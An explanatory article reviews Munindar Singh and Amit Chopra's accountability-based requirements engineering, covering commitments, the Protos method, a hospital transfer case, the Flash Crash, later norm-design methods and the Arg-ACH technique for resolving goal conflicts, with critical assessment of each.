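# Munindar P. Singh on requirements engineering for sociotechnical systems

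## What is requirements engineering, and why does Singh base it on accountability?

Requirements engineering is the branch of software engineering that deals with what a system should do, rather than how to build it. A requirement is a statement of what a stakeholder (a person or organisation with an interest in the system) wants it to achieve. Requirements engineers collect these statements, resolve conflicts between them, and write the result precisely enough for one person to build from it and another to check the work.

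Munindar P. Singh, a professor of computer science at North Carolina State University, comes to requirements engineering from multiagent systems, the study of programs that act for different owners and must interact. He wrote most of his work on accountability with Amit Chopra of Lancaster University, who completed a doctorate under him in 2008, according to Singh's *Curriculum Vitae*. They study sociotechnical systems, such as hospitals and stock exchanges, in which people and organisations interact through software and other technical means. They call the autonomous people and organisations that take part in the running system its principals, and the software that acts for one principal that principal's agent.

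In *Norms as a Basis for Governing Sociotechnical Systems* (2015), Singh gives the example of the Ocean Observatories Initiative, through which scientists and universities share underwater vehicles, buoys and databases. The initiative does not own everything its members share, and its members are peers with no authority over each other, so a designer can't decide what they will all do.

### A formula for one machine

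Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson gave the field its classical formula. Chopra, Dalpiaz and colleagues (2014), in *Protos*, a paper on turning stakeholders' needs into commitments, write it like this:

A, M ⊢ R

A is a set of assumptions about the world, M is the specification of a machine (the software), and R is the set of requirements. The symbol ⊢ means that A and M together guarantee R. The engineer's job is to find an M and a realistic A that make the formula true.

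Chopra and Singh (2016), in *From Social Machines to Social Protocols*, use the example of immunisation, where one requirement is that a physician must give a parent an appointment within a week if a slot is free. Booking software that serves parents in order of arrival would meet this requirement, assuming, for example, that physicians keep their calendars up to date. But the software also fixes the order of appointments, which the requirement left open. A physician who wants to see some children sooner, while still seeing everybody within the week, has to work around the software. After a natural disaster, a physician might also have good reason to break the one-week rule itself.

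A designer could help the physician by adding an override button and logging each use, but the log would only record who pressed the button. Nothing in A, M or R identifies the person to whom the physician owes an explanation.

A goal model is a diagram or formal description of the actors, what each one wants, and how they depend on one another. Well-known notations include i*, Tropos and KAOS. Goal models treat requirements as stakeholders' goals rather than functions of the system, an idea that Chopra, Mylopoulos and colleagues credit to the information-systems researcher Colette Rolland. Chopra and Singh don't accuse these methods of ignoring the social side, but they object that the methods end by assigning the goals to a system or its components. They write that Tropos would create one system actor for a whole healthcare system, with a consistent subset of everybody's goals, and that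 in KAOS the designer assigns goals to each software component.

This works when one organisation owns the software and can tell its staff to use it. It fits badly in the settings Chopra and Singh (2012) describe in *Interaction-Oriented Software Engineering*, where no central machine governs what the principals do. The people who join the system may also not be the people whose goals the designers modelled, and may want something else.

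### Commitments

What can a designer specify, then, if not the machine and not the participants' goals? Singh and his co-authors specify what the participants owe each other. Their basic unit is the commitment:

C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent)

The debtor undertakes to the creditor that if the antecedent holds, the consequent will hold. The example in *Protos* is car insurance:

C(INSURER, CAR OWNER, hasValidInsurance, getReimbursed)

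The insurer commits to reimbursing the owner for any damage if the policy is valid. Once the owner has a valid policy, the commitment becomes *detached*: the condition has dropped away and the insurer now owes reimbursement outright, which the notation expresses by putting "true" in the third place. When the insurer pays, it has *discharged* the commitment. If the owner holds a valid policy and the insurer does not pay for the damage, it has *violated* the commitment. (The example has no deadline. A working version would need one, since otherwise an insurer could always be just about to pay.)

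None of this depends on what anyone is thinking. Even if the insurer privately intends never to pay, it violates nothing until it acts on that intention. This is the main advantage of commitments over goals for a designer who can check whether a company paid but not what it wanted.

### Who answers to whom

A commitment is one kind of accountability relationship. In *The Thing Itself Speaks* (2014), Chopra and Singh proposed that modeling a sociotechnical system means capturing precisely which of its principals are accountable to which others, and for what. They argue that capturing less makes the design unsound, while capturing more ties the parties together more tightly than necessary. According to Chopra's publication list at Lancaster University, a workshop accepted the full paper, but the two published only a one-page abstract and put the long version online. They reworked the argument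 for a 2021 magazine article, *Accountability as a Foundation for Requirements in Sociotechnical Systems*.

An accountability requirement is a legitimate expectation for which one principal, the account-giver, must answer to another, the account-taker. A group may expect the last person out of the room to switch off the lights merely because that is its habit, but that person has to answer for the lights only once the group's organisation makes the expectation legitimate by declaring it a rule. The account-giver can still break the rule, but someone then has standing to complain and ask why.

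Computer scientists have often used "accountability" to mean traceability, the ability to tell who performed an action. Chopra and Singh hold that traceability is neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability. When a nurse leaks a patient's records, the patient may hold the hospital to account without knowing which nurse did it. A customer may hold a network provider to account for a lost connection even if an outside attacker caused it. In another of Singh's examples, Alice should act before Bob, but Bob goes first. Even a perfect, undisputed log of what happened doesn't settle whether Alice was late or Bob was early.

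The account-taker must still be able to see some information. Both versions of the paper make this a condition. If a trading firm must answer to a stock exchange for testing its software, for example, it has to produce the details of the tests when the exchange asks. So the patient has to be able to learn of the leak, though not the nurse's name.

Blame or punishment may follow once someone has been called to account, but neither has to. A nurse who gives a drug without authorisation to save a dying patient has broken a rule and must account for it, but the hospital may well reward her. Chopra and Singh therefore reject the proposal by Joan Feigenbaum and colleagues to define accountability through the penalty for a violation. Their best argument, in the long 2014 version, is that putting the penalty in the definition changes the nurse's duty to "follow the rule or lose your bonus", so once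 she has lost the bonus she owes nobody an explanation.

The comparison with Tropos uses the meeting scheduler, a standard example in requirements engineering. In the Tropos model, the person who calls a meeting depends on a participant to attend. Formally, attendance is a goal of the caller, and the participant is able and willing to bring it about. This dependency doesn't specify whether the participant is accountable for attending, or to whom. It could also hold in an office where the caller is accountable to an important guest for everyone else's attendance. Accountability can also exist without the dependency. Someone who accepts an invitation with no intention of coming doesn't have attending as a goal, but is still accountable for failing to attend. Chopra and Singh argue that the commitment makes it reasonable to depend on someone.

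In a looser, informal reading of i* and Tropos, a dependency just means that one actor relies on another for something. Chopra and Singh acknowledge this reading but reply that it lacks accountability too. They seem right about the notation. But neither version of the paper compares designs based on goal models with designs based on accountability, so neither shows that the omission leads designers who use goal models to build worse systems.

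### Five kinds of accountability requirement

The 2021 article sorts accountability requirements into two types of commitment and three other relations borrowed from law. Each has an antecedent and a consequent, as the insurer's commitment does.

| Kind | Who must answer | For what | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical commitment | The party making the promise | Bringing about the consequent once the antecedent holds | A seller offers goods for a stated payment |
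| Dialectical commitment | The party making the claim | The truth of the claim | A seller states that she owns the product |
| Authorization | The party granting permission | The other party being able to use it | A patient lets a radiologist forward her diagnosis to her primary care physician |
| Prohibition | The party under the ban | Not doing the forbidden thing | An employee must not reveal confidential information to outsiders |
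| Power | The party granting the power | The power taking effect when the other party uses it | A radiologist lets a trainee issue diagnoses after routine exams |

An authorization gives the person who holds the permission grounds for complaint if it doesn't work, as when the radiologist finds that she cannot forward the diagnosis. This may seem backwards, since one would expect her to be the one who answers for how she uses the permission. Software can uphold an authorization by blocking everyone who lacks permission, whereas Chopra and Singh treat a prohibition as something that only social means, such as sanctions, can enforce.

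Using a power changes who owes what to whom. For example, a creditor can cancel a debt without anything physical happening. A power can be used improperly, and it may cover only some cases. The trainee may have the power to diagnose routine patients but not a patient with a suspected tumour.

### The hospital case

Chopra and Singh illustrate the scheme with a 2010 study by Joanna Abraham and Madhu Reddy of how a 501-bed academic hospital moved patients from its emergency department to its inpatient neurosciences department. As designed, the process is simple. A physician enters a transfer order, a separate office called Inpatient Access assigns a bed, the charge nurses in both departments are told, the emergency nurse passes on a report, and the patient moves. Chopra and Singh list ten things that went wrong in practice and propose accountability requirements for all of them.

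The emergency nurse had to deliver the report to the neurosciences nurse, who was often not ready to receive it, so patients waited for hours. By the time the two nurses spoke, the emergency nurse had sometimes forgotten important details. In the 2021 article's solution, neurosciences authorises emergency to upload the report electronically whenever it is ready, and emergency commits to uploading it in good time. This would probably help, but much of the help would come from the upload itself, new software that lets one nurse write without the other listening. The article acknowledges that the authorisation presupposes suitable technology.

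Tracking free beds was a harder problem. Departments were supposed to tell Inpatient Access when a bed came free but often didn't, in some cases because a nurse near the end of a shift wanted to avoid an hour of cumbersome work. Chopra and Singh propose that neurosciences commit to the hospital to update the information as soon as a bed is free. They say this doesn't guarantee compliance and only gives the hospital grounds to hold the department to account. The fix also has a problem by their own standard, because the hospital can only call neurosciences to account for beds it can see are free, and staff were hiding free beds. The duty to report beds seems to have existed already. The hospital lacked a way to notice when staff ignored it, or a reason for a tired nurse to do the extra hour of work.

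The third example is incomplete lab work. Inpatient departments complained that patients arrived from the emergency department poorly looked after and with tests missing, while the emergency charge nurse did not think the patients' condition was emergency's responsibility. Here the problem does look like one of accountability, because the two sides disagreed about who was responsible for what. In the 2021 solution, emergency commits to the patient that the lab work will be complete. Since overwork is a legitimate excuse, the solution also gives employees the power to decline assignments beyond their capacity. In the long 2014 version, emergency makes its commitment to the receiving departments instead, and the hospital commits to monitoring workloads.

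The same authors, using the same case and nearly the same vocabulary, arrived at different but sensible requirements seven years apart. The vocabulary helps an analyst state requirements clearly and see whom they leave out, but it doesn't determine which requirements to choose. For example, Chopra and Singh read Abraham and Reddy as treating the patient as an object that departments pass around, whereas here the patient becomes a party with standing. For choosing requirements, the 2021 article points to Protos, at least for commitments.

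This case is Chopra and Singh's reanalysis of someone else's published study, and no hospital tried their requirements. They write that modelling accountability does not mean the ten problems will go away. The case is good evidence that one can describe a messy organisation in these terms, but it gives very little evidence about the effects of doing so.

### When everyone keeps the rules

On 6 May 2010 US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes, an event now known as the Flash Crash. Chopra and Singh bring it up in the long 2014 version to illustrate sanctions. Investigators, they report, had not found any firm that broke the rules, and pointed to a complex pattern of trading as the potential cause. Had there been irregularities, sanctions would likely have followed. (In 2015 US prosecutors did charge a British trader with manipulation that they said had contributed to the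 crash.)

The example is more awkward for the thesis than the 2014 account of it suggests. If that account had been complete, every principal would have met every accountability requirement and the market would still have failed. A model of exactly who was accountable to whom would have shown nothing wrong.

Chopra and Singh could reply that the market had the wrong requirements. If the exchange were accountable for halting trade when prices fall too fast, a crash of this kind would mean that somebody had violated a requirement. That reply is fair, and it supports the idea that accountability requirements are a good way to write down what the parties owe. It gives less support to the claim that a designer needs nothing more. To know that the market needs such a rule, and where to set the threshold, somebody has to study how the trading algorithms behave in combination. Those algorithms are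 private, and Chopra and Singh present leaving them out of the model as one of the benefits of their approach. A column on AIhub, a website about AI research, raises the same concern about AI, arguing that ethics frameworks for individual models cannot govern what emerges when agents connect.

### Can software be accountable?

One of the ten hospital problems was that the medical records software did not notify nurses when a physician ordered a transfer. Chopra and Singh make the IT operator accountable for this, not the software. The operator commits to the hospital that departments will get the notice, and must then configure the software to match. The long 2014 version states outright that it makes little sense to call a piece of software accountable for scheduling a meeting. Only principals can give or take accounts, and there has to be a principal behind whatever the software seems to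 do.

This follows almost directly from their definition of a principal as a legal person. It is a sensible rule for keeping a company from escaping responsibility by blaming its computer, but it isn't based on any examination of what software can or can't do.

Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, want software to take part in accountability. They agree that norms and commitments matter, but argue that accountability also requires a process in which one side gives an account, the two sides debate it, and a judgment follows, perhaps with a remedy. In their fictional example, a relief robot delivers supplies late after an earthquake, and its human operator questions it. The robot explains that an obstacle was missing from its map, and that a rule had kept it from requesting a new map because the old one was only two hours out of date. The operator then changes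 the rule. Cranefield and Oren disagree with Chopra and Singh less than it appears, because a robot can supply the explanation while the organisation that sent it still answers for the delay. The 2021 article had also already called similar capabilities, from earlier work by Cranefield, Oren and a colleague, useful.

Singh and Chopra's recent papers add language models to this work, and mostly focus on getting the messages right. No title from 2024 to 2026 on Chopra's publication list mentions accountability. In *Strabo* (2026), Christie, Singh and Chopra formalize the checkout rules in a Google-led standard for AI shopping agents, and get their own agents to work with Google's samples. In *Ahoy* (2026), Joshi, Singh and Chopra build agents that take a user's goal in plain English, such as buying an item within a budget. The language model then chooses among the messages the rules allow at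 that moment, and a separate program checks its choice against those rules.

That program does not judge whether the price is good; Joshi and colleagues leave that judgment to the model. So an agent could accept a quote far above the user's budget without breaking any rule of the exchange. By the 2014 reasoning, the agent cannot be held accountable for this. The user has made a commitment to the seller, and whether the user can hold the model's maker accountable depends on what, if anything, the maker committed to.

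## How does Protos turn stakeholders' needs into commitments?

Protos is a method for deriving the commitments in a sociotechnical system from its stakeholders' needs. Chopra and colleagues presented it at a requirements engineering conference in August 2014. They write about commitments rather than accountability in that paper. The term "accountability requirement" comes from a workshop abstract that Chopra and Singh published the same month, in which they describe Protos as a partial answer to how a designer can derive a specification made of such requirements.

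### Designing the protocol and designing the agents

Protos splits the design work in two. The stakeholders agree on a protocol, meaning the set of commitments among roles such as insurer, mechanic and car owner. Each principal who later takes up a role designs an agent to suit its own requirements.

Chopra and colleagues illustrate this with an insurer that wants to approve any part a mechanic orders for more than $500. An engineer following the classical formula would build the rule into the ordering software, which would refuse such orders until it held a record of the insurer's approval. If the repair is urgent, or the person who approves orders is on holiday, the mechanic has to wait. In Protos the same requirement becomes a commitment:

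C(MECHANIC, INSURER, price(item) > 500, getApproval(item) precedes order(item))

Now no software stops the mechanic from ordering the part straight away, but she would be breaking her commitment and may lose money if the insurer later refuses approval.

Chopra and colleagues expect this freedom to lead to innovation. Their example is the airport, which began as a place for passengers and carriers to do business. In 1947, Brendan O'Regan turned it into a place to shop. A design that forced everybody to pursue the founders' goals would not have allowed that. Chopra and colleagues concede that some innovations are undesirable and that most will leave somebody worse off.

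The mechanic can choose her own software and run her business as she likes without breaking any commitment, but ordering an expensive part early does break one. Chopra and colleagues mention both as freedoms that the protocol gives her, which is awkward because they said earlier that participants are free to innovate as long as they comply. In the 2016 paper on social protocols, Chopra and Singh deal with this better by allowing for "good violations". A physician might exempt a child from immunisation for a medical reason missing from the official list, and perhaps save the child's life. If good physicians keep doing this, the stakeholders have grounds to change the protocol.

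### Two new formulas

Zave and Jackson's formula contains a single machine, M. Chopra and colleagues replace it with a set of agents, Ag, and a protocol, S:

A, Ag, S ⊢ R

With one agent and an empty protocol, this reduces to the classical formula. Suppose a mechanic, Alessia, has an agent that always gets approval before ordering an expensive part. Her agent, the insurer's agent and the protocol together guarantee the insurer's requirement. If Alessia switches to an agent that never asks for approval, the guarantee is lost even though the protocol hasn't changed.

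The people who write the protocol can't use this formula, because they don't know who will join or with what software. They work with another one:

Aₛ, E, S ⊢ R

Aₛ is their set of assumptions about the domain, and E is the assumption that all principals keep their commitments. Chopra and colleagues call E purely formal. It makes explicit that a requirement is met by keeping a commitment, not merely by making one. It doesn't predict that people will behave, and nobody has to promise good behaviour before joining. When real principals join, their agents' specifications replace E. For example, if Cristina, a mechanic, makes getting approval one of her own requirements and builds her agent to match, the guarantee holds without E.

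The formula therefore describes only what happens if everyone complies. That is a large gap in a method whose main attraction is that it allows for people breaking their commitments. *Revani* (Kafalı, Ajmeri and Singh, 2016), a later method for checking privacy rules, addresses this gap with a model checker, a program that searches through the possible courses of events. The checker can be run with or without the assumption that everyone complies. In the paper's example, a physician commits to logging out after viewing a patient's record. Under the assumption that she does, the requirement that every session gets closed holds. Without that assumption, the checker finds the case in which she never logs out, so the hospital learns which requirement depends on her.

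### The rules

The stakeholders' work at any moment consists of three sets, which Chopra and colleagues call a design configuration. S contains the commitments so far, A the assumptions so far, and N the needs that nobody has dealt with yet. At the start N contains every requirement, while S and A are empty. The stakeholders then apply one rule after another until N is empty. The rules speak of teams, where a team is one or more stakeholders acting as a unit. These are the main ones:

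- Need refinement replaces a need with a more specific one. The stakeholders add to A the assumption that meeting the specific need is enough.
- Commitment introduction is for a team that needs *q*. It obtains another team's commitment to bring about *q* if *p* holds. The team now needs *p* instead of *q*, or else the stakeholders simply assume that *p* will hold.
- Cyclic commitments are for two or more teams that can help each other. When there are two, each commits to meeting the other's need if its own is met, and they swap needs.
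- Subteams lets a team divide a need among its parts.
- Onus lets a team accept a need as its own job. The need leaves N, and the acceptance goes into A as an assumption.

The stakeholders can also refine a commitment after making it, and the refined commitment may be weaker than the original. For example, a commitment to provide coffee for payment might become a commitment to provide coffee for payment in euros, which doesn't help a customer who has only dollars.

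Chopra and colleagues work through a car insurance example in eight rows. In plain words, it goes like this:

| Row | Rule | What changes | Needs still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (start) | Nothing yet | Owner: be prepared for emergencies. Insurer: sell insurance. Mechanic: get paid |
| 2 | Need refinement | Being prepared becomes having cover and having an emergency response | Owner: cover, emergency response. Insurer: sale. Mechanic: payment |
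| 3 | Cyclic commitments | The owner commits to buying if covered, and the insurer to covering if the owner buys | Owner: sale, emergency response. Insurer: cover. Mechanic: payment |
| 4 | Commitment refinement | Buying becomes giving personal data and paying a fee. Cover becomes repair of the car | Owner: data, fee, emergency response. Insurer: repair. Mechanic: payment |
| 5 | Commitment refinement | Repair becomes "found" and "fixed" (presumably, finding a mechanic who then fixes the car) | Owner: as before. Insurer: found, fixed. Mechanic: payment |
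| 6 | Cyclic commitments | The mechanic commits to fixing the car if paid, and the insurer to paying if the car is fixed | Owner: as before. Insurer: found, payment. Mechanic: fixed |
| 7 | Subteams | The insurer splits payment between its manager, who approves it, and its finance department, which transfers the money | Owner: as before. Insurer: found. Mechanic: fixed. Manager: approval. Finance: transfer |
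| 8 | Onus | Everyone accepts what is left | None |

The finished protocol has four conditional commitments, two between owner and insurer and two between insurer and mechanic. If the mechanic waits for the money while the insurer waits for the repair, neither has violated anything and the car stays broken. To break this deadlock, the design relies on row 8, where the mechanic accepts the onus of fixing the car and the insurer's staff accept the onus of paying. But an onus is an assumption in A rather than a commitment in S, so the mechanic owes it to nobody. On Chopra and Singh's view of accountability, no one would have standing to complain if the mechanic did nothing.

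### What the soundness theorem guarantees

Chopra and colleagues prove that any design that follows the rules from start to finish is sound. By this they mean that the final A and S are consistent and together entail all the original requirements. The proof sketch relies on the fact that A, S and N taken together always entail R. This is true at the start, when N is the same set as R. One can then go through the rules and check that none of them destroys the entailment. When N is empty, A and S must entail R on their own. (Consistency needs no proof, because the definition of a finished design already demands it.)

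The theorem depends heavily on what the stakeholders put into A. Suppose that in row 1 the owner had accepted the onus of being prepared, the insurer the onus of selling insurance, and the mechanic the onus of getting paid. N would be empty after three steps, and the design would be sound with no commitments. Chopra and colleagues draw a small example of such a path and label it "Do it in-house". No rule requires that a team be able to do what it accepts, or that a refinement be true.

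In a sound design, then, no need has been overlooked. Checking for this is useful, but it doesn't measure how good the design is. The insurance example is sound, yet it leaves the car owner to arrange the emergency response alone, even though that response was half of what the owner wanted.

Four of the Protos authors had already published a method that covers some of this. In *Exploring Alternative Designs for Sociotechnical Systems*, Aydemir, Giorgini and colleagues (2014) model what each actor can do, and a debtor in their models should be capable of everything it commits to. An automated planner then looks for a low-cost set of actions and commitments that satisfies everyone's main goals. They tried the method on the University of Trento's travel reimbursement system. It requires designers to describe each actor's goals and abilities, whereas a Protos specification leaves out what goes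 on inside a participant.

Conflicting needs are harder to handle. The car owner might also want privacy, which conflicts with giving personal data to the insurer. An optional rule in Protos records the conflict and removes one of the two needs from N. If designers may use this rule, the theorem fails, because they can empty N by discarding requirements. The rule also provides no basis for choosing which need to keep. Chopra and colleagues acknowledge both problems, say that the design process in essence fails in the privacy case, and suggest using argumentation to decide which requirement to keep.

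### The London Ambulance session

To try out the method, Chopra and colleagues recruited eight doctoral students in computing who already knew goal modelling. After a lesson in Protos, the students jointly designed a protocol for the London Ambulance System, using a description Jeff Kramer and Alexander Wolf published in 1996. The description has nine stakeholders, so the organisers merged two so that each student could play one.

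The students finished with an empty N. In the part of their design that the paper prints, four commitments form a chain:

- The call taker commits to informing the resource allocator once the call taker has taken down the incident.
- The resource allocator commits to the radio operator to allocate an ambulance once informed.
- The radio operator commits to sending the crew its instructions once there is an ambulance.
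- The crew commits to reaching the caller once it has the instructions.

This clearly describes who passes what to whom, but it seems to serve the caller poorly. If the radio operator forgets to send the instructions, the crew has no duty to come, and the operator's commitment was to the crew, not to the caller. The caller gets no ambulance and, at least in the printed part, can hold nobody to account. In the hospital examples from the accountability papers, by contrast, the patient can hold the hospital to account whichever nurse made the mistake.

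The printed steps also don't match the printed rules. When the call taker commits to informing the resource allocator, the allocator's need passes to the call taker, who then accepts the onus for it. Neither form of the commitment introduction rule passes the need to the debtor, who here is the call taker. The paper labels this step as the form in which the stakeholders assume that the condition will hold, but that form adds an assumption to A (that the call taker has taken down the incident). Under the other form, the allocator would need the condition.

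In *Designing Sociotechnical Systems with Protos*, a workshop paper from two months earlier, Aydemir, Giorgini and Mylopoulos (2014) give a version of the rule in which the debtor takes over the need and the creditor takes on the condition. They also report a study with eight participants on the same ambulance case, so the students were probably using this version. It seems better than the conference paper's version, where a need can vanish as soon as somebody promises to meet it, because the debtor still has to deal with the need before the design is finished. The extra need doesn't undermine the soundness proof. The missing assumption leaves only a small gap in it, since the call taker had already accepted the onus of recording the incident.

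Chopra and colleagues claim four advantages over i*, based on a comparison with an existing i* diagram of the ambulance system:

- The students could refine their commitments together until the interaction was concrete.
- They could state conditions, which an i* dependency lacks.
- The rules kept the process focused.
- Crossing off needs showed how far along they were, and an empty N told them when to stop.

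Reading the two notations is enough to confirm the points about conditions and the stopping rule. The claims about focus and progress concern how people work, and the evidence for them is thin. Nobody modelled the same case in i* for comparison, and the paper reports no measure of time or quality.

The authors call the evaluation preliminary and note its limits. The case had few stakeholders compared with a national health system, for example. The students knew little about ambulance services and didn't explore designs beyond those in the document they were given, although they did negotiate details that it lacked. They were also cooperative, and the authors expect real stakeholders to be more aggressive, perhaps to the point where the design fails. Aydemir and colleagues say to start again from the original requirements if needs remain and no rule applies. In practice, this would happen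 whenever nobody is willing to accept responsibility for a need, although strictly speaking a rule always applies, because the onus rule fits every need.

The session did not test the claim about innovation. The authors expect innovation to come from building agents for a protocol and taking part in the resulting system, but the session ended with a protocol and no one went on to do either.

### Before and after Protos

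The idea of specifying a protocol instead of a machine came from interaction-oriented software engineering, which Chopra and Singh set out in a 2012 paper. That paper focuses on why designers should write protocols, and it covers the messages that create commitments in more detail than Protos does. In its example, a patient asks a physician for an appointment, and the physician offers 14:00 or 16:00. When the patient picks 14:00, she commits to turning up and the physician becomes committed to confirming the slot. Confirming it commits the physician to turning up too. Protos sets messages aside to explain where the commitments come from. The 2016 paper on social protocols includes messages again and adds authorizations and prohibitions to the commitments.

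The most direct published criticism of Protos comes from Singh's own group. Kafalı, Ajmeri and Singh (2019) write in *Desen* that Protos offers an abstract design process but no concrete support for producing specifications. The criticism is fair, because the commitment introduction rule specifies what happens to a team's needs once it has obtained a commitment, but not whom to ask or what to offer in return. The Protos paper had already called a methodology and tools "crucial" future work.

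Desen, like Revani before it, uses another extension of Zave and Jackson's formula:

A, M, N ⊢ R

N now stands for norms rather than needs, and M, the machine's mechanisms, returns. The designer drafts a set of norms and mechanisms and uses a model checker to test it against the requirements. If the draft fails, the designer revises it using a catalogue of patterns. One pattern narrows a prohibition, for example to let a physician talk to a patient's family without consent during a national emergency. Another, called Mechanize, replaces a norm with a technical control.

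Mechanize makes software that blocks the mechanic's order a legitimate choice again. Kafalı and colleagues' rule of thumb is that mechanisms cost more than norms but carry less risk. This seems more sensible than always preferring commitments. An insurer that loses a few hundred dollars on an unapproved part can dispute it afterwards, but a hospital can't take back a patient's record once somebody has published it.

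Kafalı and colleagues also tested the patterns with 32 graduate students, a kind of study that Protos lacks. The students were split into two groups. Both learned to write norms, but only one received the patterns. The researchers compared the students' work with model answers. The group with patterns covered 65% of the norms in the model answers, compared with 62% for the other group, and 67% of the norms it wrote were correct, compared with 62%. It took 63 minutes on average, while the other group took 58. None of these differences was statistically significant. The patterns did significantly improve coverage and correctness among students who had no knowledge of norms or no industry experience of conceptual modelling, but those are small subgroups of a small sample. Neither group used Protos, so the study provides little evidence about whether Protos's rules help anyone.

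Few people outside this circle of co-authors seem to have used Protos or published a critique of it, though its underlying idea has lasted better. Singh's course slides, *Social Computing and Decentralized AI* (2024), still describe sociotechnical systems in terms of norms that autonomous principals may violate. Other groups also write about "normative requirements", but they don't always mean the same thing. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Marsso and colleagues, 2024) deals with the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms relevant to software in fields such as transport and healthcare.

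## How does Arg-ACH choose between conflicting goals?

In Protos, stakeholders can record that two needs conflict but have no basis for choosing which one to keep. Singh, Pradeep Murukannaiah, Anup Kalia and Pankaj Telang developed Arg-ACH, a method for making that choice. It adds argumentation to the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), a technique from intelligence analysis.

Murukannaiah, Kalia and colleagues (2015) argue in *Resolving Goal Conflicts via Argumentation-Based Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* that goals conflict because stakeholders hold contradictory beliefs, or assumptions about the world. Two goals conflict if one belief supports the first goal and opposes the second, while another belief does the reverse. An analyst can therefore settle the conflict by finding out which beliefs are well founded.

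The main example is a city that has just foiled a terrorist attack. The train authority wants more security on trains, the hotel authority wants more at hotels, and the city can afford only one. US intelligence suspects an attack on trains, while British intelligence suspects an attack on hotels.

The example only partly fits the premise. The agencies disagree, but the city has to choose because its budget is limited. Even if everyone expected attacks on both targets, the two authorities would still compete for the money. The premise works best when stakeholders share an aim, such as saving lives, but disagree about how to achieve it, and less well when they want different things.

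### Counting the evidence against each goal

Richards Heuer devised ACH to help intelligence analysts choose among several explanations or predictions. He wanted to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already thinks and to discount the rest. The analyst draws a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, then fills it in row by row. Only evidence against a hypothesis counts towards its score, and the analyst chooses the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.

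Murukannaiah and colleagues put goals in place of the hypotheses and stakeholders' beliefs in place of the evidence:

| Belief | Trains | Hotels |
|---|---|---|
| US intelligence suspects an attack on trains | Consistent (0) | Inconsistent (−1) |
| British intelligence suspects an attack on hotels | Inconsistent (−1) | Consistent (0) |
| The trains recently got security systems from a company called XYZ | Inconsistent (−1) | Neutral (0) |
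| Total | −2 | −1 |

Hotels win because the two agencies cancel each other out, leaving the new equipment on the trains to determine the result. The table doesn't record whether either agency is reliable or whether the equipment works.

After reaching a total, the analyst checks it against their own judgment and looks for more beliefs if the two differ. This is odd for a technique meant to reduce confirmation bias, because an analyst who likes the answer has less reason to keep looking.

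### Adding arguments and scores

In Arg-ACH, the analyst follows the steps of ACH but builds arguments from argumentation schemes, which are reusable patterns of informal reasoning. In the scheme for expert opinion, for example, the reason to accept a claim is that an expert in the relevant field made it. Each scheme comes with critical questions about its weak points. For expert opinion, these include how credible the expert is, whether other experts agree, and whether the claim rests on evidence. The analyst fits beliefs into the scheme, writes down any assumption needed to fill a gap, and looks for more beliefs to answer the questions.

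In the city example, the analyst works through the questions about US intelligence and finds that the agency has helped to foil several attacks and has shared the messages behind its warning. The point about XYZ's equipment becomes an argument from analogy: New York trains with the same equipment have not been attacked, so these trains should be safe too. A critical question is whether attackers have struck anywhere that had the equipment, and the analyst finds that they have, on the Delhi metro.

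The analyst then gives each argument three scores that add up to 1, for belief, disbelief and uncertainty. These are the scores in the example:

| Goal | Argument | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains | For: US intelligence suspects trains | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Trains | Against: British intelligence suspects hotels | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Trains | Against: the trains have XYZ equipment | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
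| Hotels | For: British intelligence suspects hotels | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Hotels | Against: US intelligence suspects trains | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The belief score for a goal is the average of the *belief* in each argument for it and the *disbelief* in each argument against it. The disbelief score works the other way round, and uncertainty is whatever remains. For trains:

- Belief = (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.5) ÷ 3 = 0.63
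- Disbelief = (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3) ÷ 3 = 0.20
- Uncertainty = 1 − 0.63 − 0.20 = 0.17

For hotels:

- Belief = (0.2 + 0.1) ÷ 2 = 0.15
- Disbelief = (0.6 + 0.8) ÷ 2 = 0.70
- Uncertainty = 1 − 0.15 − 0.70 = 0.15

The goal with the highest belief score wins, so the city should now protect the trains.

The winner changed because the analyst weighted the evidence, which ACH also allows. Murukannaiah and colleagues mention a weighted version of ACH but leave it out for brevity. With the analyst's belief scores as weights in the ACH table, the evidence against trains totals 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 and the evidence against hotels totals 0.8, so trains win there too. Arg-ACH adds a prompt to look for the facts behind the weights and a record of what the analyst found, which is useful when somebody later asks why trains were chosen over hotels.

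Averaging is flawed because an extra argument for a goal can lower the goal's belief score. Suppose the analyst finds another, weaker argument for trains, with belief 0.5 and disbelief 0.1. The belief score for trains falls from 0.63 to (0.8 + 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.5) ÷ 4 = 0.60. Adding a worthless argument against trains instead, with a disbelief of 1, would raise the score to 0.725. Neither would change the winner here, but either could in a closer contest. For example, a goal with a single supporting argument at 0.8 beats a goal that has an equally strong argument plus another at 0.5, because the second goal averages 0.65. Murukannaiah and colleagues call choosing the highest belief score a simple heuristic, and suggest that future work explore other ways to combine and compare the scores.

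### Twenty students and a database

To compare the two methods, Murukannaiah and colleagues recruited 20 students and trained ten in each method, with a breast cancer diagnosis as the practice problem. The students then worked on the terrorism problem with a third goal added, more security at airports. They could search a database of 34 hypothetical beliefs about attacks in Mumbai. The database was deliberately incomplete and included conflicting information.

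| Measure | Arg-ACH group compared with ACH group | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | Longer | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Keywords searched | More | Yes (p = 0.04) |
| Length of belief chains | Longer | Yes |
| Share of assumptions stated explicitly | Higher | Yes |
| Agreement on how to rank the goals | Closer | Yes (p = 0.04) |
| Number of beliefs used | More | No (p = 0.11) |
| Perceived difficulty | Harder | No (p = 0.226) |

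According to the paper's abstract, Arg-ACH is easier to use, and according to its conclusion, Arg-ACH improves belief coverage, defined in the paper as the number of relevant beliefs in the analysis. The results support neither claim, and the trend was toward Arg-ACH being more difficult.

The formats partly explain two of the significant results. ACH can combine beliefs only by putting several in the same row, so its shorter chains are unsurprising, as Murukannaiah and colleagues acknowledge. They also counted every unjustified score as an implicit assumption. An ACH table has no obvious place to justify a score, while an argument graph is designed for that.

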